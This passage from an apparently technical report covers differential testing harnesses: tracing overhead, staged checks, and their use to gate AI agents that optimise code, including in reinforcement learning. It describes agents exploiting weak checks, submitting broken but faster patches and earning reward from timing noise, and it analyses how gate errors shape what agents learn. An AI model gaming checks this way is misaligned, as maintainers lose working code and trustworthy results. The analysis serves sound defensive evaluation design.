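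Suppose a harness has 200 tests that take 2 seconds each, and it runs each test three times on each version. If recording doesn't slow the tests down, the runs take 200 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes. Ten machines would cut the wait to 4 minutes but use the same total machine time. The time per test has to include restoring the starting state and launching a new process. If that preparation took half a second for each of the 1,200 runs, it would add 10 minutes of machine time.

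The base version is the same for every candidate, so the harness can run it once and reuse its records. Each candidate then takes 20 minutes, and the total for 100 candidates falls from about 67 hours to 34. In the Google survey by Gulzar and colleagues, around 21% of respondents said they saved the output of a known good version and compared new versions against it.

Reusing saved runs of the base version is safe only if a fresh run would produce the same records. An upgraded library or operating system image can change the records, and so can the current date or new data from an outside service. If the base version's results vary between runs, comparing saved runs from a lightly loaded machine with candidate runs from a busy one could make the candidate look less stable than it is.

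To guard against this, the harness can label each saved record with a hash of everything that went into it: the base version's code, the image, the input, the starting state, the seed and the clock setting. If any of these changes, it runs the base version again. A daily rerun of a few base tests would catch differences caused by anything the label leaves out. The harness should save the raw records as well as the normalised ones, because the maintainers may later decide that a mask removes too much, and they can't recover the missing text from a masked copy.

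### How much recording slows a program

Capturing return values, errors and printed text usually adds little running time. Memory snapshots can add much more, as PolDet's did. The slowdown from recording system calls depends on the tool and on how often the program makes them.

By default, `strace` pauses the program even at calls that the user didn't ask to see. Chaignon (2020), in *strace –seccomp-bpf*, found that a build of the Linux kernel took twice as long under `strace`, even though the tool was displaying only one kind of call. Syromiatnikov and Levin (2020), in *strace*, measured two other workloads with and without a seccomp-BPF filter that avoids those pauses. Esteves, Macedo and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability*, compared `strace` with two eBPF tools, Sysdig and their own DIO, on a benchmark of the database RocksDB.

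| Recorder | Workload | Untraced | Traced | Slow-down | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strace` | building the Linux kernel | 12 min 27 s | 24 min 54 s | 2.0× | Chaignon |
| `strace` | rebuilding `strace` itself | 39.8 s | 110.3 s | 2.8× | Syromiatnikov and Levin |
| `strace` with filter | rebuilding `strace` itself | 39.8 s | 57.5 s | 1.4× | Syromiatnikov and Levin |
| `strace` | copying 512,000 bytes one at a time | 0.54 s | 20.2 s | 37× | Syromiatnikov and Levin |
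| `strace` with filter | copying 512,000 bytes one at a time | 0.54 s | 0.80 s | 1.5× | Syromiatnikov and Levin |
| `strace` | RocksDB | 3 h 48 min | 6 h 30 min | 1.7× | Esteves and colleagues |
| DIO (eBPF) | RocksDB | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 12 min | 1.4× | Esteves and colleagues |
| Sysdig (eBPF) | RocksDB | 3 h 48 min | 3 h 56 min | 1.04× | Esteves and colleagues |

If the worked case slowed down as much as the rebuild of `strace` did, it would take 111 minutes instead of 40, or 58 minutes with the filter.

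The byte-copying test is a best case for the filter. The filter selected only `accept`, a network call that the copying program never makes, so `strace` had nothing to record. A harness for `export_report` has to record writes, which are most of what the base version does, so a filter would reduce the overhead much less.

The eBPF tools were faster, but their records were incomplete. DIO dropped 3.5% of the calls in the RocksDB benchmark, about 19 million out of 549 million. Sysdig couldn't give the file path for 45% of the events it collected. In a harness, DIO's dropped calls would have made the run inconclusive.

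Simpler eBPF programs add less overhead. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, recorded one kind of event in each of three workloads: accepting 50,000 web connections, creating 50,000 files and starting 50,000 processes. Recording only the start of each system call increased processor time by 0.8% to 1.7% for connections and processes, and by 8% to 9% for files. A harness also has to record whether the operation succeeded, and some types of eBPF program need a second attachment to do this. In one set of tests, the second attachment raised the overhead for files to as much as 13%.

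Complete tools did worse in the same study. Four tools that turn events into a graph of what affected what lost 90% to 100% of their records in most workloads. A fifth, eAudit, lost none and added 5.9% overhead for connections and 12% for files. It saves a plain stream of calls without building a graph, and a differential harness needs only that stream while the program is running.

Writing the trace to disk can slow the program. In *DepGraph* (2021), tracing every available kernel event added less than 1% to the running time of a calculation, but 42% to that of a disk-heavy benchmark, because the trace competed for the same disk. Esteves and colleagues kept their logs on a separate drive. Traces can also use up storage. At 100 bytes per call, 549 million calls would fill about 55 GB. Once the harness has reduced a trace to its effects and found a match, it can delete the candidate's raw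 trace.

None of these measurements covers overlay file systems or deterministic execution. Houssel and colleagues say periodic file-system snapshots are more efficient than ptrace, the interface behind `strace`, but give no figure. A team that plans to use an overlay or a tool such as DetTrace would need to time its own tests with and without it. DetTrace runs threads one at a time, so the slowdown is likely to be greatest for programs that normally use several processors at once.

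### Timing speed without recording

The harness shouldn't measure a candidate's speed while it records system calls, because recording slows the two versions by different amounts.

The byte-copying program makes one read and one write per byte, or about 1,024,000 calls, and `strace` added 19.7 seconds, roughly 19 microseconds per call. The base version of `export_report` makes 1,003 calls, and the revised version, which merges the writes, makes 4. Suppose they take 5 and 4 milliseconds untraced, respectively.

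| Version | Untraced | Added by `strace` | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | 5 ms | 19 ms | 24 ms |
| revised | 4 ms | 0.1 ms | 4.1 ms |

The real speed-up is 1.25 times, but in the traced runs it appears to be almost 6 times. Ranking candidates by traced times would therefore favour those that made fewer system calls, even if they did more work between calls. Esteves and colleagues also warn that the slow-down from tracing can hide contention, where threads competing for the same resource delay each other. A parallel candidate that loses time to contention in production might not do so under `strace`.

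The speed test therefore needs its own runs, with no recorder attached. The harness should run both versions afresh on the same otherwise idle machine, alternating between them, because saved timings may reflect a different processor temperature or different workloads from other users of a shared machine. After timing ends, it can check the return value and the finished files to confirm that the run did the work. Timing 20 of the tests ten times with each version would take another 13 minutes.

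Before testing any candidate, the team can time the base version against itself to see how small a speed-up the test can detect. If two sets of base timings often differ by 5%, a measured gain of 3% is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Costs at Google in 2019

Gulzar and colleagues studied these costs in large-scale use, but only at one company and on the hardware of the time. Of the 117 engineers who answered their survey, 66 named slow tests as a problem, the most common answer. About 47 chose an option that combined a shortage of resources with flaky results, so the survey doesn't show how many had each problem.

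The researchers also examined logs from one of Google's testing frameworks, covering 282,423 runs of 2,104 differential tests. Of the tests that engineers did not start by hand, 61% ran once a day or less. About 4% of the tests took between 2 and 146 hours. The researchers conclude that such tests use too many resources to run on every code change, and that teams keep them as a last check alongside faster unit tests.

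Google's tests that finished within half an hour spent 63% of their combined job time comparing outputs. The longest tests spent more of their time running the programs. At the 63% ratio, the 40 minutes of runs in the worked case would add 68 minutes of comparison. But Google's outputs were unusually large, since a single record could have thousands of fields. A harness for small functions should spend far less time on comparison, especially if it compares hashes first.

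Using fewer inputs cuts all these costs. Of the 68 respondents who sampled their data, 49 used simple methods, such as picking records at random or taking the first 1%. A random sample can easily leave out the one row with a missing amount.

The logs should also show how much work the tests created for reviewers, but the paper contradicts itself. Its text reports that 168,901 runs finished with differences and 93,921 without, while its table swaps the two numbers. The share of runs with differences is therefore either 60% or 33%. If an engineer spent five minutes on each run with differences, the total would be about 14,100 hours in the first case and 7,800 in the second.

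Some of that time would go to differences that no edit caused. The team whose test reported a significant regression when it compared code with itself also found that noise kept it from detecting small or gradual regressions.

### Passing takes longer than failing

A harness can stop as soon as it confirms a difference, but it must finish every planned run before reporting that it found none. Gröninger and colleagues report that ChangeGuard takes an average of 1.15 seconds to prepare an edit for testing, 1.67 seconds for the first run and 1.01 seconds for each later one, so stopping early saves about a second for each run skipped.

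A difference on the first run therefore appears after about 3 seconds. This happened for 76 of the 299 edits in the study. If no difference appears, the tool continues to its limit of 300 runs:

1.15 + 1.67 + 299 × 1.01 ≈ 305 seconds,

or about five minutes. Stopping after 200 runs would save 101 seconds, a third of the total, at the cost of the single difference found in the last 100.

Harmless edits take the most computation to check because they need the full set of runs. If a code-improvement agent gets better at preserving behaviour, more of its candidates will need all of those runs, and the average check will take more computation.

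Stopping early also limits what the harness can report. If it stops when `export_report` raises the wrong error, nobody learns about the missing warnings or the index file until the next attempt. That is acceptable when the harness only has to report pass or fail, but a developer fixing the code would probably prefer to wait for the full list of differences.

### Running the cheap checks first

Because one confirmed difference is enough to reject a candidate, the harness can save time by starting with quick checks. For the worked case, with the base version's records already saved, the order could be:

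| Stage | What runs | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tests that have caught faults before, once each, comparing return values, errors and output streams | 40 s |
| 2 | the other 180 tests, once each, adding files, arguments and global state | 6 min |
| 3 | 20 tests that write files, traced with `strace` at a slow-down of 2.8 | about 2 min |
| 4 | all 200 tests twice more with new seeds, comparing every channel except system calls | 13 min 20 s |
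| 5 | untraced speed test of both versions | 13 min 20 s |

A person then reviews any differences that the maintainers' table says to report without failing the candidate.

A candidate that passes every stage takes about 35 minutes. If 40 out of 100 candidates fail at stage 1, 20 fail at stage 2 and the other 40 reach the end, the total is about 26 hours, compared with 59 if every candidate went through every stage. Rerunning the failed tests to confirm the differences would add a little to the 26 hours.

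Stage 3 comes after stage 2 although it is shorter, because the best order also depends on how many candidates each stage rejects. If the stages catch unrelated faults, the harness should run them in increasing order of

machine time / share of candidates rejected.

Suppose stage 2 rejects 30% of the candidates that reach it and stage 3 rejects 5%. Their ratios are 6/0.30 = 20 and 1.9/0.05 = 38, so stage 2 goes first. The team can take these shares from its logs, but the logs will understate what later stages can catch because those stages never see the candidates that fail early. Sending a few rejected candidates through all five stages would correct for this.

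## Using the harness as a pass-or-fail check on AI agents

Rejecting a candidate after one confirmed difference saves machine time but can discard good work. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often agents break code and how often the harness is wrong.

### What current benchmarks and tools check

Benchmarks that measure how well agents speed up real code all require patches to be correct, and they mostly rely on ordinary tests to check this.

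*GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) contains 102 tasks from the histories of ten codebases. For each task, a language model wrote performance tests that time the code and use assertions to compare its outputs before and after the change. Some tests are hidden from the agent. A patch succeeds if it passes every assertion and runs at no less than 95% of the speed a human expert achieved.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the projects' existing unit tests, selecting those that exercise the code the expert changed in each of its 498 tasks. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for 102 tasks in three Python libraries, with a median of ten unit tests per task. It measures running time and memory use only if a patch passes.

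*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that repeatedly sends an agent back to improve its own patch. Its evaluation uses GSO and 100 of the SWE-fficiency tasks, so it relies on those benchmarks' checks. Codeflash, a commercial optimisation tool, runs a project's existing tests and new regression tests that it generates, then gives the change to a developer to review.

| Benchmark or tool | Correctness check | Channels compared | If the check fails |
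|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | assertions in generated tests | outputs named in the assertions | the task counts as unsolved |
| SWE-fficiency | existing tests of the changed code | whatever those tests assert | the patch scores the same as no change |
| SWE-Opt | existing tests of the target function | whatever those tests assert | no performance score |
| PerfAgent | the checks of GSO and SWE-fficiency | as above | the agent sees the failure and tries again |
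| Codeflash | existing and generated tests | not specified in its overview | the agent may repair the patch |

None of the five describes a separate comparison of standard error, system calls, leftover files or changed arguments. A unit test can check any of these, but only if its author thought of it. The candidate version of `export_report` would fail if the project had a test expecting `ValueError` for a text amount. The tests would probably miss its extra index file, because few people test that no extra files appear.

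Agents have exploited weak checks of this kind. Ma and colleagues added safeguards that reject certain patches designed to beat the measurement. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of GPU programs that an optimisation harness had accepted, 39.5% of which were incorrect.

### What a gate does to 1,000 patches

Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches, of which 200 change binding behaviour and 800 are harmless. A check with ChangeGuard's measured rates would catch about 139 of the 200 (69.5%) and wrongly flag about 232 of the 800 (27 in every 93).

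| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes behaviour | 139 | 61 | 200 |
| Harmless | 232 | 568 | 800 |
| Total | 371 | 629 | 1,000 |

Only 139 of the 371 rejected patches (37%) are bad. Of the 629 that pass, 61 are bad, so the gate cuts the share of bad patches from 20% to just under 10%. It also rejects about five harmless patches for every three bad ones.

These figures treat an inconclusive result as a pass. A stricter gate would leave those patches undecided. At ChangeGuard's rates, it would pass 431 patches, of which 18 (4%) are bad, and leave 198 undecided. About 155 of those 198 are harmless, so it makes more sense to rerun the undecided patches with better inputs than to reject them all.

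The results also depend heavily on how often the agent breaks code. In Shetty and colleagues' tests of models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 4.0 produced correct patches for 70% of tasks and o4-mini for 45%. Codeflash's founder, saurabh (2026), reports in *90% Failure Rate* that 62% of GPT-4o's attempts to optimise a function introduced bugs. A post in the Python forum thread *Plot Twist* gives the same figure, based on more than 100,000 attempts. This is probably a high estimate, because Codeflash sells a remedy and GPT-4o is an old model. The next table applies the same gate to three base rates.

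| Patches that change behaviour | Rejected | Rejections deserved | Passed | Passed patches that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 311 | 11% | 689 | 2% |
| 20% | 371 | 37% | 629 | 10% |
| 62% | 541 | 80% | 459 | 41% |

Most rejections of a careless agent's changes are right, but a pass is weak evidence that a change is good. When the agent is careful, a pass is fairly reliable, but nearly nine in ten rejections are mistakes. An agent that improves during training moves from the bottom row towards the top, so even if the check seemed fair at the start, most of the work it rejects can end up being good.

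A harness that runs the whole project in a restored environment may do considerably better than ChangeGuard, which has to invent the results of outside calls. If it avoided the 21 false alarms caused by those invented results, it would reject 52 of the 800 harmless patches instead of 232, and 73% of its rejections would be correct. Recall could improve too, since real objects let more runs reach the changed lines. But a real environment also produces unstable results, so a team can't assume these gains without measuring them.

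Choosing among several patches weakens any gate. PerfAgent keeps the fastest patch that passes its tests, which is a natural thing to do. But broken code may well be faster, because it can skip necessary work. Suppose 10% of passing patches are broken and these are always the fastest. If an agent submits five passing patches and the system keeps the fastest, the chance of keeping a broken one is

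1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

The harness should therefore test the selected patch again, on inputs that played no part in the selection.

### Four responses to a reported difference

Rejecting every change that fails the check is the simplest response and the easiest to defend, provided that false alarms are rare. It treats a missing warning and a corrupted report alike. That is appropriate if the maintainers have said that changes must preserve both, since a large speed-up shouldn't excuse an agent for dropping a required warning.

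A score penalty allows that trade. It also requires a measure of how bad a difference is, and the number of differences is a poor one. The changed error type may do more harm than the index file from `export_report`, but it appears only on rows with text amounts, while the index file would appear on every input.

A benchmark can also penalize failed patches through the way it averages scores. In SWE-fficiency, an agent's score on a task is its speed-up divided by the expert's, and a patch that fails the tests gets the same score as leaving the code unchanged. If the expert made the code five times faster, a failed patch scores 0.2 and a correct patch that makes it 1.2 times faster scores 0.24, so an agent has little to lose on a single task by trying a risky change. But the benchmark averages scores across tasks with the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores. Suppose the expert's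 speed-up is 5 on each of two tasks. If one agent doubles the speed on both, it scores 0.4 on each and averages 0.4. If another matches the expert on one task and breaks the code on the other, it scores 1 and 0.2, for a harmonic mean of 0.33. An ordinary average would give the second agent 0.6 and put it ahead.

A third response is to send the difference back to the agent for a repair or an explanation. Deng and colleagues report that on GSO, the number of tasks with a failed build or test fell from 53 in the first round to 5 in the fifth, while the average speed-up rose from 2.5 to 6.4 times. Part of the fall occurred because some tasks had used up their budget before the fifth round, but returning failures to the agent still saves patches that outright rejection would have discarded.

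When an agent's patch fails the check, a repair is safer to accept than an explanation. Pradel gives the example of a pull request that was meant to add support for other array libraries to a SciPy function, but also changed the function's result on a small list of numbers. The pull request's description gives no reason for the change. If the agent could add one afterwards, it would be defending its own mistake. The gate can instead require the agent to name the entry in the maintainers' table that permits the difference or, if there is none, to repair the patch or accept the rejection. The final check needs inputs the agent hasn't seen, because the agent may otherwise fix only the cases the harness reported.

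Human review is the best response to an ambiguous difference, but also the slowest. At five minutes each, reviewing the 371 rejections from the first example would take 31 hours and recover up to 232 harmless patches. That may be reasonable for patches a company wants to merge, but a training run can involve too many attempts to read, so people can only check samples.

### What errors teach an agent in training

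In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many edits and gradually produces more of the kinds that earn a high reward. If a speed-up must pass the gate to earn a reward, the agent also learns from the gate's errors.

ChangeGuard's false alarms mostly affect edits that move or remove calls, as substantial optimisations often do. Random false alarms would do less damage. If the gate wrongly rejected 29% of correct edits at random, the average reward for each correct edit would fall by 29%, but a large speed-up would still earn more than a small one. The agent would learn more slowly but in the right direction.

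These numbers are invented to show the effect. An edit that passes scores 1 if it is timid, 2 if it is bold and correct, and 5 if it is broken, because a broken edit leaves out necessary work. The noisy gate wrongly rejects 5% of timid edits and 60% of bold, correct ones, and it correctly rejects 69.5% of broken ones. The accurate gate's rates are 1%, 5% and 95%.

| Edit | Noisy gate, rejection earns 0 | Noisy gate, rejection costs 1 | Accurate gate, rejection earns 0 |
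|---|---|---|---|
| timid | 0.95 | **0.90** | 0.99 |
| bold and correct | 0.80 | 0.20 | **1.90** |
| broken | **1.53** | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Under the noisy gate, edits that break the code earn the highest average reward. Adding a penalty for rejection makes them less attractive, but it lowers the average reward for bold, correct edits almost as much and for timid edits very little, so the agent learns to make timid edits. In this example, timid edits earn more than bold, correct ones and fail less often, so only better detection, not a penalty of any size, can make the gate favour bold, correct edits.

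Timing noise also favors minimal edits. Ye and colleagues cite a test in which researchers timed 500 pairs of identical programs and measured an average speed-up of 1.12 times. An agent rewarded for such results could earn a reward while changing almost nothing, so the reward should start at speed-ups larger than the noise.

In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something like both tendencies in existing agents. They asked agents to add small optimisations to the LLVM compiler. Sonnet 4.6's patches were valid as often as the human experts' but improved substantially fewer programs. Gemini 3 Flash's patches improved about as many programs as the experts' but produced somewhat more invalid rewrites. The researchers didn't train the agents, so they can't tell what caused the difference.

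Misses are the more serious error in training because an agent can repeat them. In the example, a broken edit has a 30.5% chance of passing, but if the harness doesn't record a channel, a change that appears only there passes every time. In that case, an agent that drops the warnings from `export_report` gets a slightly higher reward than one that keeps them.

False rejections still matter because faulty tests are common even in well-known benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. An agent trained on these problems would get no reward for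 correct work unless it also guessed details that the tests happened to require.

An agent asked to speed up code has less to guess, because the base version is its reference, but an overly strict comparison can still reject a correct change. Xu and colleagues point out that LLVM's usual tests compare the compiler's output as text, so they fail a patch that produces `b + a` where the reference has `a + b`. Xu's team instead used Alive2, a tool that tries to prove that the optimised code behaves like the original or is more precisely defined.

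### Replacing tests with proofs

Ye and colleagues apply the same idea to agents' rewrites in general. In their method, an agent has to supply a faster function *f′* along with a proof that

*f*(*x*) = *f′*(*x*) for every input *x*.

Both versions are written in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against the unchanged original. Nobody has to write a specification or choose test inputs, and an agent gains nothing by guessing which inputs the evaluators will use.

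One example program finds the longest increasing sequence that can be made by deleting elements from a list. The original tries both keeping and skipping each element, which can take 2^*n* steps for a list of length *n*. The agent's version fills in a table in about *n*² steps, which made it more than 4,000 times faster in the test. The proof shows that each entry in the table equals the result the original would compute for that part of the list.

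Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent produced faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 short functions. The median speed-up across all 189 was 1.12 times, and 38 functions became more than twice as fast. This is some evidence that a strict check needn't limit agents to minor optimisations. But the researchers didn't run the same agent without the proof requirement, so it's unknown which optimisations it avoided because they were hard to prove.

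Larger programs gained less. Few existing applications are written in Lean, so the researchers had agents translate 40 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. They then optimised 17 of the translations with 92 proved rewrites, which sped up 47 of 51 test scenarios. The average speedup across all 51 was 1.12 times. The optimised translations were still about seven times slower than the original programs and were faster in only three scenarios.

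The researchers also didn't prove the translations correct. They checked them by differential testing, comparing exit status, output bytes, changes to files and timeouts, a wider set of channels than any of the five benchmarks and tools above describes. Across the 40 programs, the translations passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. Proving that an optimised function matches its translation doesn't restore behaviour that the translation had already lost.

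The proofs cover return values, along with exceptions and changes of state that the program expresses within Lean. They don't cover files, network access, calls to code in other languages, speed or memory use. Concurrent programs would need a different definition of equivalence. For `export_report`, a proof could cover a core function that takes the rows and returns either the report's lines and the identifiers of skipped rows, or an error. That would settle change (a) and most of (b), but checking the rename and the index file would still need a harness.

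Ye and colleagues suggest extending the method to outside effects by treating a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it makes. Someone would then have to decide which requests matter and whether their number or order matters. The maintainers of `export_report` faced the same decision over the merged writes.

A proof gate can also reject good work. An agent may fail to find a proof because the rewrite is wrong or because the proof is too hard. Requiring exact equality rejects even harmless changes in rounding. These drawbacks may be acceptable for code that calculates and has few outside effects, because a proof rules out missed differences within the behaviour it covers. Most existing software isn't written in Lean and does have outside effects, so for now a proof can replace only part of a differential harness.

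### Gate, penalise or report

The best treatment for each channel depends on how clearly the maintainers can define the binding behaviour and how rarely the comparison gives false alarms. These are reasonable defaults for a request to make code faster:

| Channel | Reject the candidate for | Reduce the score for | Only report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return values | any difference beyond the stated tolerance | | |
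| Errors and exit status | a different error type, exit code or signal, or a timeout only in the candidate | | wording and causes |
| Standard output | any difference after normalisation | | |
| Standard error | missing or altered warnings that people or programs use | a much larger volume of messages | progress bars and debug messages |
| System calls | a broken ordering rule, a missing `fsync`, or a new network connection | | the number and size of other calls |
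| Files and processes | different contents or permissions, unapproved new files, leftover processes | disk space used by an approved cache | access times |
| Arguments and global state | changed arguments or process-wide settings | extra memory | private fields and working caches |

The middle column contains only drawbacks that vary in degree. A candidate that uses 5% more memory to run twice as fast may be worth accepting, and SWE-Opt measures time and memory separately, which shows this tradeoff. The maintainers still need an upper limit, beyond which the candidate fails. A doubtful difference in behaviour doesn't belong in this column, because penalising false alarms discourages bold edits and gives the agent no information about what it did wrong.

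A channel should start in the last column and move to the first only after the team has tested it on harmless edits like those agents make. If 59 such edits in a row produce no false alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. Return values and error types will likely pass early. System calls will probably take longest because speed-ups change them so often. Until they pass, the gate can use a more direct test, which is to kill the program partway through a write.

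A candidate with inconclusive results should earn nothing until the harness has run it on better inputs, but it shouldn't lose anything either.

The team also needs to review some of the candidates that pass. In the example with 1,000 patches, a random sample of 60 passes would contain about six bad ones. If several of those have the same fault, the harness probably lacks a channel or a kind of input. Reviewers should look first at the largest speed-ups, since those most influence what the agent learns and are the most likely to come from skipped work.
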